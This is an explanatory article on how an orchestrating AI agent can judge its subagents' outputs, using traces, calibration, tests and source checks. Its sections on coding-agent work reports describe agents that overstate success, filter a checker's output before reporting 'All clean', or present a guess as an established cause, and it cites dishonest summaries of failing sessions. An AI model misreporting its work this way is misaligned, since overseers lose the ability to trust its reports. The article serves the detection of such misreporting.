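# How an orchestrator can judge the accuracy of its subagents' outputs

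## What does an orchestrator receive, and what makes a signal of accuracy valid?

In many systems built on large language models, one model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, hands them to other model instances, called subagents, and writes the answer from what they return. Engineers also call the orchestrator the lead agent, main agent or parent. Each subagent is an agent in the usual engineering sense, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web search or a command line. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) stress that the orchestrator creates its subagents while the task is running, choosing a role, a model, tools and some starting context for each.

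The orchestrator then has to decide which results to build on, usually without having seen the work. The ten models that Gao and colleagues ran as orchestrators scored lower on combining results than on splitting the task or delegating it. A language model gave those scores, and its score for combining covered completeness and coherence as well as filtering out bad results, so the finding is only indirect evidence of how well orchestrators tell right results from wrong ones. Scale makes the decision harder. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites the developer Moonshot's figure of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system, but does not treat it as independently confirmed. Rereading every step of a run that size would defeat most of the purpose of delegating.

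### One delegated task from start to finish

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a working example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The system answers research questions by searching the web and other collections. In one test, the system had to list all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500, a share index of large American firms.

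The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it to an outside memory, because the system cuts off its context (the text a model can take into account at one time) beyond 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. It then writes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the subtask. A subagent given ten of the companies, for example, searches, reviews the results, adjusts its next query, and eventually returns a list of names. The lead agent waits for the whole batch of subagents to finish and cannot steer them while they work. It reads what they return and either creates more subagents or writes the answer. Finally, a separate CitationAgent goes through the documents and the draft to find the passages that support the claims.

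The citation step comes after the lead agent has chosen which findings to use. Its purpose is to attribute claims to sources, and a correctly attributed claim can still be false. For example, a web page can fully support the claim that someone sits on a board she left last year.

### What arrives and what gets lost

An orchestrator mostly receives a short text, the subagent's report. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. These summaries are deliberately short because models recall information less accurately as their context fills up, but they leave out most of the evidence. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, the orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, while the tool calls and their results stay in the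 subagent's own conversation. The software saves the trace, the full record of the subagent's steps, in a separate file, but the orchestrator does not get it by default. The orchestrator does get a few facts about the run, such as a notice that the output is partial if the subagent stopped because it reached its turn limit.

Sometimes a subagent's work also produces an artefact, such as a file, a code change or a database entry. Anthropic recommends that subagents store such work outside the conversation and pass back a reference to it, to avoid a "game of telephone". The orchestrator can then open the artefact itself instead of relying on a report's description of it.

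Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost when agents pass on written summaries. The tests used 56 small interactive worlds whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and inherited only a 300-character note from the agent before. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight rounds had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Changing the agent caused no loss, and compressing the record once caused a little. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. These percentages do not apply directly to subagent reports, because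 Liu tested chains of successors and 300 characters is far shorter than a normal report, but repeated compression plausibly causes loss there too. A report to the orchestrator compresses the work once, and subagents with their own subagents, or an orchestrator that keeps summarising its summaries, compress it again.

A summary can also keep a fact but change its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests alterations including a shortened handoff that turns a firm stop into a caveat.

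Information can also be lost when the orchestrator delegates. In one case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator had instructions that file contents would arrive in a field named "file_data", but it left out the name when it delegated the coding. The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program, a tool for reviewing contracts, never received the contract. Counting this as a subagent error would be wrong, because the orchestrator left out the field name.

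### Three things that "accurate" can mean

Suppose the subagent in the ten-company example lists the directors in its report and says that it checked each company's latest filing. Calling the report accurate could mean that its claims about the world are true, so the people listed do sit on these boards. It could mean that its account of the work is true, so the subagent did open the ten filings. Or it could mean that the subagent completed its assigned task of finding the full, current board of each company.

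Whether a subagent's findings are true, whether it describes its work accurately, and whether it completes the task are separate questions. Suppose a subagent has to list the boards of ten companies from their filings. If it opens six filings and fills in the other four boards from its training, it may have every name right and still give a false account of its work. If it returns nine correct boards and admits that it could not find the tenth, its report is true but the task is unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for programming work, where an unfinished task can come with an accurate report and a successful one with an inaccurate report. Anthropic describes a case in which one subagent's findings may all have been true, but the task was not carried out as intended. Given an instruction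 as loose as "research the semiconductor shortage", that subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

Each meaning of accuracy needs its own reference, something outside the judging model to compare the output with. The reference for claims about the world is a source or a known answer, and the reference for the subagent's account of its work is the trace. For the task, it is often the state of some system. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

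A measure labeled "accuracy" may not test whether claims are true. Anthropic graded its research system partly on "factual accuracy", which meant whether the claims matched the sources, so a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken page would pass.

### Judging one output and measuring a rate

During a run, the orchestrator has to decide whether a particular list should go into the answer, generally without a known answer to check it against. People can measure how often such lists are wrong later, over many runs, using known answers and human checkers.

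An orchestrator can learn little from a single result about how often a subagent succeeds. Anthropic advises running the same task several times because agents' results vary between attempts, and an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, so even three successes are weak evidence that it is reliable.

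If 80% of a subagent's claims are true, the orchestrator can reasonably be 80% confident in the next claim before anyone examines it. But that rate doesn't help it identify the false 20%. To do that, it needs a signal that differs between true and false claims.

### What makes a signal valid

A signal of accuracy is valid if it is more common with accurate outputs than with inaccurate ones. If 98% of both accurate and inaccurate reports are fluent and well laid out, those qualities are not a valid signal. Validity also depends on the kind of accuracy being judged. A trace showing that a subagent opened ten filings is good evidence that its account of its work is accurate, but weaker evidence that the names it reports are right.

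The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more often the signal appears with accurate outputs than with inaccurate ones. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is worthless, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

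The rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

Most of the vocabulary comes from medical testing. For a check that accepts or rejects outputs, sensitivity is the share of accurate outputs it accepts. The false acceptance rate, which doctors call the false-positive rate, is the share of inaccurate outputs it accepts. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the sensitivity divided by the false acceptance rate.

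An orchestrator might receive 1,000 claims from its subagents, of which 800 are true, and use a check that accepts 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Rejected | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| All claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 claims that pass, 760 are true, or 92.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.30, about 3.2, which raises the odds that a claim is true from 4 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1.

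A rejection also has a likelihood ratio, 0.05 divided by 0.70, or about 0.07. It greatly lowers the odds that a claim is true, but 40 of the 180 rejected claims (22%) are still true. An orchestrator that discards every rejected claim therefore loses one true claim for every 3.5 false ones it removes.

Much of the 92.7% reflects how many claims were true before the check ran. With the same check and only 500 true claims in 1,000, about 76% of the accepted claims would be true. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for diabetes with a likelihood ratio of 12, far better than the check here. When one person in ten has the disease, a positive result raises the probability only to 57%. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, doctors by custom require a ratio of at least about 3 for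 a positive diagnosis, a minimum that the check in the table would barely meet.

For the same reason, the share of correct verdicts is a poor way to describe a check. The check in the table is right about 900 claims in 1,000, but accepting every claim would be right about 800. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to a large multiple-choice exam and was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

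A check's two rates can also change from job to job. For their corrections to work, Choi and colleagues have to assume that the examples used to measure a judge resemble the outputs it will later judge. A check measured on crude errors may let through far more than 30% of subtle ones.

### Signals that come as scores

Many signals are graded, such as a stated confidence of 85% or a judge's mark between 0 and 1. Reducing them to accept or reject throws information away. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Likelihood ratios* about medical tests, whose results also come in degrees.

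A score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its numbers match the frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims marked 80% are true. It separates well if true claims tend to get higher scores than false ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots sensitivity against the false acceptance rate as the cut-off for acceptance moves from strict to lax. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked accurate output scores higher than a randomly picked inaccurate one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The yes-or-no check in the table gives only one point on the curve, and joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.825.

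A subagent that wrote "80% sure" beside each of the 1,000 claims would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUROC of 0.5, so the orchestrator could not use its scores to tell which claims were false. A subagent that wrote 99% beside every true claim and 98% beside every false one would be badly calibrated but have an AUROC of 1. An orchestrator should prefer the second subagent. Given enough cases with known answers, an engineer can map badly calibrated scores onto sensible ones, but no relabelling will separate claims that all got the same score.

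### Why a second check may add little

If a second check has the same two rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, running the 820 accepted claims through it multiplies the odds that an accepted claim is true by 3.2 again. The second check accepts 722 of the 760 true claims and 18 of the 60 false ones, so 97.6% of the claims it accepts are true.

If the second check errs on the same claims as the first, it accepts the same 820, and the share of true claims stays at 92.7%. Its likelihood ratio is still 3.2 over all 1,000 claims, but only 1 among those that passed the first check, because the second check accepts all of them, true or false. Real pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. For example, if the second check accepts 95% of the remaining true claims and 80% of the remaining false ones, a second full round of checking raises the share of true claims only to 93.8%.

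Such overlap is common enough to worry about. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, compared two language models on 1,119 entries. Both were right on 620 and both were wrong on 274. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 133 (calculated from the published counts). In most of the shared mistakes, the models rejected a genuine reference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models also accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when the solutions came from a model similar to themselves.

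## How far can a subagent's own report and stated confidence be trusted?

A subagent's own report is the first evidence an orchestrator gets about its work. The report takes very little effort to read, and it comes from the model that did the work. Detailed evidence on how such reports go wrong comes from a similar setting, where coding agents report to human developers.

### What coding agents misreport

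Yang and colleagues studied what coding agents get wrong in their reports, using a collection of real conversations between developers and agents called SWE-chat. The developers had agreed to log their sessions and published the logs alongside their code. The researchers selected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. They compared each disputed claim with the trace and could classify 339 of them. They call these claims "unfaithful", meaning that the trace contradicts the claim or that the claim goes further than the trace supports, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

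The agent overstated its success in 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). One agent had to update a pull request, a proposed code change awaiting review. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main copy. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client instead of the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

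Agents misreported what they had observed in 13.3% of the claims. In one case, an agent ran a code checker, filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean". The remaining line showed only that the checker had gone through 236 files, and a later run found a formatting error. In 8.3% of the claims, agents credited real evidence or work to the wrong source, object or version. One reported that its fix was on a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

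Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. (The shares total slightly more than 100% because some claims fell into two categories.) One faulty explanation came from an agent investigating why an audio player was silent. A delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report presented this as the established cause, although nobody had run a test that isolated the component.

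Most of these agents had done real work, so signs of real work are weak evidence that the accompanying claims are true. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports a similar case. While helping to prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files but also invented three claims about how the study worked, and it presented both in the same confident tone.

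### How often reports contain such claims

The 69.3% figure covers mistakes that a developer noticed and an agent admitted, so it doesn't measure how common misreporting is. To measure that, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

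One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful only if they found evidence against it or could point to the part that went beyond the trace, so a missing test was not enough. They left a claim unresolved if the evidence was unavailable, but still counted its report towards the 435. The true share in this sample could therefore be higher than 37%. The sample is also unusual because it comes from early users of one logging tool, working in public repositories, and sessions whose output the developer threw away may have left no logs. We can reasonably conclude that unfaithful claims are common in reports on real programming work, but the share of reports containing one may differ from 37% in another system.

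Yang and colleagues leave it to future research whether their result applies to orchestrators. Subagents often have narrower tasks and write shorter reports, and many do research, where there is no program to run. It is hard to say whether these differences make their reports more or less faithful. But the developers tried the result, which orchestrators often don't do. The user with the broken plugin found the problem on the first attempt, whereas an orchestrator may write "the plugin now starts normally" into its answer without testing it.

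Newer models may also misreport less. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a test from Anthropic's documentation in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reportedly wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, against 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are the developer's own figures, reported second-hand, and the failures in the test were visible in the session. Overstatements such as "Done" are subtler, because the agent may not have noticed that anything was missing.

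### Comparing a report with its trace

An orchestrator with access to the trace can check a report without repeating the work. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the complete report and the trace up to when the report was written. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the trace, using the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong. For example, it checks a claim of completion by looking at how much of the required work the trace covers. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons.

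For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and traces with only a plain request to find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the plain request. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of targets found), and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The counts behind the scores, reconstructed here from the published precision and recall, are easier to interpret:

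| | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims in the test | 1,872 | 484 |
| Flagged by FaithDetector | 42 | 421 |
| Flagged after the plain request | 78 | 289 |

About one claim in five was unfaithful. Of these 484 unfaithful claims, the plain request missed 195 and FaithDetector missed 63. Faithful claims were about 7.5 times as likely as unfaithful ones to go unflagged by FaithDetector, and about 2.4 times as likely with the plain request. When FaithDetector doesn't flag a claim, the chance that the claim is faithful rises from 79.5% to 96.7%.

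The comparison can't show which part of the method helped. FaithDetector was given the categories and also had to give a verdict on each claim it identified, while the plain request let the model choose what to mention. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. Some disagreements between FaithDetector and the annotators were matters of judgement. FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent never looked at the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

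For the ten company boards in the earlier example, the trace would show whether a quoted passage appeared in the filings the subagent opened and whether it reported any board without a source. It would not show whether the filings were correct or current.

The trace can also be incomplete. The agent that reported "All clean" had filtered out the checker's other messages before they reached its record. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of the 395 disputed claims they studied because the records did not establish the state of the work. An orchestrator can avoid reading the whole trace by giving it to a separate checker and looking only at the flagged claims and their evidence, but then it depends on that checker's error rates.

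### Stated confidence and its measures

A subagent can also state how sure it is with a number or phrase in its answer, such as "90%" or "probably". This is called verbal confidence. Engineers can estimate confidence from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gave to each word fragment as it generated the text, or from how often repeated attempts give the same answer.

An orchestrator mostly has to work with the confidence its subagents state, because many commercial models don't expose token probabilities. Token probabilities depend on wording, even though they look more objective than a model's own estimate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but divide the probability between them. *DualStake* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions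 can also weaken the link between these probabilities and the model's real uncertainty.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In Sánchez's data, agents answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and it was right 82.9% of the time. Since all its answers fall in one group, its ECE is the gap between those figures, 15.6 points. Fable 5's answers fell into four groups, and the weighted average of its gaps is about 4.5 points.

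GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or above, so its numbers also give an orchestrator little basis for choosing which answers to check. In the harder version of the test, which hid the relevant documents among others, the study's six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and provisional corrections lowered the share to about 50%. That is still a lot of confident mistakes, though the exact share in this small study depends on the grading.

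The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For an answer given with 98% confidence, the squared difference is about 0.96 if the answer is wrong and 0.0004 if it is right. Lower scores are better, and a model can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than its actual estimate. The score depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones as well as on calibration, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

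### How good current models' confidence is

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, according to Lin and colleagues' summary. The same study found that later training on human preferences could make the models' confidence less reliable. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) may explain why models overstate their confidence. It traces much of the overstatement to a small set of internal components that help write the confidence statement but respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably.

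On short questions, the best recent models do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had one minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. One of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newer models, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a good score.

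The reliability of stated confidence also depends on how hard the task is. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An orchestrator that assigns both hard and easy tasks therefore can't read "90%" the same way in every report. Even on harder material, though, some models are well calibrated when they are most confident. On tasks about mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2, but only 0.008 at its top confidence level. Gemini 3.1 had the same average error, but its error at the top level was also 0.12.

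Results are worse on long tasks with tools, which are closer to what subagents do. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A fresh instance of the same model then read each finished code change, explored the project without being able to run tests, and estimated the chance that the change was correct.

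| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The AUROC values matter more here than the inflated averages, because rescaling can fix only the averages. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues used rescaling to reduce the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates would be near 35%, which is of little help in choosing which code to accept.

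Seeing the finished work didn't clearly improve the estimates. Those made before coding started separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though the differences were small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that a plausible-looking solution makes the estimating model more confident. When the researchers told that model to look for bugs first, its estimates fell and calibration improved. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally for working and failing code, so they were no better at separating the two. For the other two models, they seemed to fall more for failing code, but with 100 tasks that difference is also uncertain. Because a second instance made all of these estimates, they are only indirect evidence about the confidence a subagent would state in its own report.

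Lin and colleagues studied agents' confidence in their own responses over runs of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which agents' confidence was again too high to use as a probability but had some value for ranking. Each kind of task therefore needs its own test of whether a subagent's "80%" deserves more trust than its "60%".

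A subagent's stated confidence also depends on its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after it was trained to use a search tool. On one set of competition mathematics problems, training with a code interpreter lowered it from 97% to 87%. The researchers suggest that noisy search results inflate confidence, while running code gives the model definite feedback. The model is tiny by current standards, and 87% is still far too high for wrong answers. But the rise in confidence with search is a bad sign for research systems, whose subagents mostly search.

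Training can improve a model's stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, which cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms. *DualStake* trains research agents to state their confidence in the evidence and in the answer separately, which would help an orchestrator distinguish a weak source from a doubtful inference. Someone who can't retrain the model can still use its confidence as one input among several. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a separate classifier for each agent on human labels, using verbal confidence, token probabilities, consistency, a model judge's scores and the agent's position in the plan as inputs.

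### What happens when a summary drops the caveats

Even well-calibrated confidence helps only if it reaches the orchestrator. Suppose subagents produce 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, as in the earlier example. They mark 600 claims as "confirmed in a company filing", and 570 of these are true (95%). They mark the other 400 as "from a news article, not confirmed", and 230 of these are true (57.5%). If the orchestrator can check only 400 claims, it should check the unconfirmed ones, which include 170 of the 200 false claims.

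If a summary lists all 1,000 claims as plain statements, each has the same 80% chance of being true, and checking 400 at random will find about 80 false ones. The AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.5, even if the summary gets every name right. Later steps can gather new evidence, but the summary doesn't show which claims the subagents doubted.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary handoffs routinely cause this loss. An agent that was torn between two answers may pass on exactly the same text as an agent that was sure, and a neat format then makes the doubtful answer look checked. In the paper's experiments, models that received a signal of the earlier uncertainty were less overconfident in every comparison. In the audio case from Yang and colleagues' study, the uncertainty was lost when "might not receive audio" turned into a definite cause.

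As Shi and colleagues point out, a single confidence percentage doesn't show whether the doubt comes from a weak source, an ambiguous question or conflicting evidence, and each calls for a different next step. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state with the text. That would carry more information, but people could not easily read it, and an orchestrator would need access to its subagents' internal states. A subagent can instead explain its doubt in a sentence, which is cruder but works with any model.

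Multiplying a subagent's confidence percentages is also risky, because it assumes that the errors are independent. If a subagent is 90% sure of each of ten board lists, multiplying gives a 35% chance that all ten are right. But if all ten came from one directory that is either current or out of date, the chance could be as high as 90%. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. Depending on how the steps are connected, both succeed half the time or never, but multiplying gives a quarter in either case. The orchestrator therefore needs to know where the claims came from before it can combine their probabilities.

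### What a checkable report contains

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the version of the work it refers to, the conditions of the test, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin, for example, could have reported that the plugin started with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. Sánchez asks for a "receipt" for each claim, meaning a pointer that someone else can follow to a fixed document. An ordinary citation may not qualify, since a model can cite a document that doesn't support the claim. For a subagent that looks up company boards, these proposals come to roughly the following:

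| What to include | Example | What the orchestrator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The source passage for each claim | The paragraph of the filing that lists the directors, with its location | Compare the names with the passage |
| The date or version | The filing of 12 March | Look for a newer filing |
| Searches and commands, with unfiltered results | The search for the filing and the page it returned | Confirm that the subagent opened the filing |
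| What failed or remains unchecked | No filing found for the tenth company, names taken from its website | Send another subagent to look |
| Confidence, with the reason | 70%, because two sources disagree about one director | Consult a third source |

The subagent writes most of its report itself, so any of it could be wrong. A quoted passage is useful mainly because the orchestrator can look for it in the original document. Where possible, the software should attach search results and command output directly, so that the subagent can't shorten them or make them look better.

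A subagent can also be too cautious. It can avoid every unfaithful claim by reporting almost nothing, or by attaching the same warning to everything, which is as uninformative as giving no warning. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a method for scoring reports on an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work. Only the faithful one should score well. They have not yet tested whether reports of this kind help the people or agents who receive them make better decisions.

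## When can an output be checked against tests, sources or known answers?

An orchestrator can check a subagent's result if it has a reference to compare the result with. It can run tests on code, look up a booking in a database, or read the source of a research finding. Occasionally an engineer already knows the answer. Engineers call this reference-based evaluation. It usually gives stronger evidence than the subagent's own report because it doesn't rely on the subagent, but references can also be wrong or incomplete.

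### Running tests

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, shows how testing normally works. The tasks come from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the project as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the patch has to pass both. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something.

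Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it works as it should in all its intended uses.

An orchestrator usually has weaker tests than SWE-bench does. The project's existing tests can show that a patch broke something, but nobody has yet written a test for the new fix, so a model has to write one. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how well this works on 449 tasks. Of the 229 first patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Both models are old by now, but the cause is general, because a model that misreads the task can write the same misreading into its test.

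A test no longer provides independent evidence about an output once an agent has used the test's results to revise it. When agents revised their patches after seeing the test results, another 22 of Claude's patches passed the visible tests, but only 8 more passed the hidden tests as well (calculated from the published counts).

The orchestrator also needs to know that the tests ran. Wu and colleagues report that repairing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in one version of the benchmark. A list of the tests that ran, with their results, is safer evidence than a single "passed".

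### Inspecting the state of a system

If a subtask should change something, the orchestrator can check directly whether the change was made. It writes down the expected state before the work starts, then reads the actual state with its own query after the subagent finishes. In Anthropic's flight-booking example, that means searching the database for the reservation. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent pushed its changes to the wrong copy of a project. The same check would have caught this mistake, because the pull request would have shown no new changes.

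The usual mistake is to check too little of the state. A reservation may exist but have the wrong date, or the subagent may have booked the flight twice. The expected state should therefore include what must stay the same. Agents often change too much, at least in programming. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 77 patches that had passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. Of these, 27.3% differed because the agent had changed more behaviour than the developers had.

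A state check also doesn't show what steps the subagent took, so a correct database entry could be the result of an improper procedure.

### Checking a sentence against its source

Suppose a subagent returns the sentence "Ms Lindqvist joined the board in 2021 and chairs the audit committee", with a link to the company's filing of 12 March. The checker first splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false independently. It then opens the filing, rather than relying on the subagent's quotation, and finds the passages about Ms Lindqvist. Finally, it decides whether those passages support each claim.

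| Claim | Passage in the filing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Lindqvist is on the board | Her name is in the list of directors | Supported |
| She joined in 2021 | "Director since 2021" | Supported |
| She chairs the audit committee | She is a member, and someone else is the chair | Contradicted |

Without the split, the checker would have to accept a false claim or reject two that the filing supports. Even the supported claims can be false if the filing is wrong or out of date. To find that out, the orchestrator needs a later filing or another source that wasn't copied from this one.

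A sentence may then pass through several agents before reaching the final answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent that introduced an error by comparing each sentence with the input given to the agent that wrote it. A model first searches that input for supporting passages. If they don't fully support the sentence, the sentence counts as a hallucination. The model then tests the sentence against only the passages that came with a citation, and finally against only those whose sources the sentence itself cites. A true sentence can therefore fail, for example because the agent dropped a citation. The method's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so its results are approximate.

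Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source research systems. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. The researcher agents, which write notes from many search results, made mistakes in 47% to 71% of theirs. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Checking only the subagents' outputs would have missed all the errors the orchestrator introduced, so the final answer also needs to be checked against the sources.

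The method assumes that each agent's input is right, so an agent that copies a wrong note passes. To catch the error, someone has to check the note itself against the original document. Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, and telling it to avoid uncited information. These changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their cited sources supported.

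### How often research agents' citations hold up

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models. Software checked whether each link opened, and a model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of citations whose pages supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

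A working link is very weak evidence that a claim is accurate. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the sources supported the facts in only 47.7% of cases. A working link from that model therefore had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

More searching didn't help either. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. They tested only two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an orchestrator shouldn't trust a subagent more just because it searched a lot.

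Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper cites the DRACO test, in which the best system scored only 65% on citation quality.

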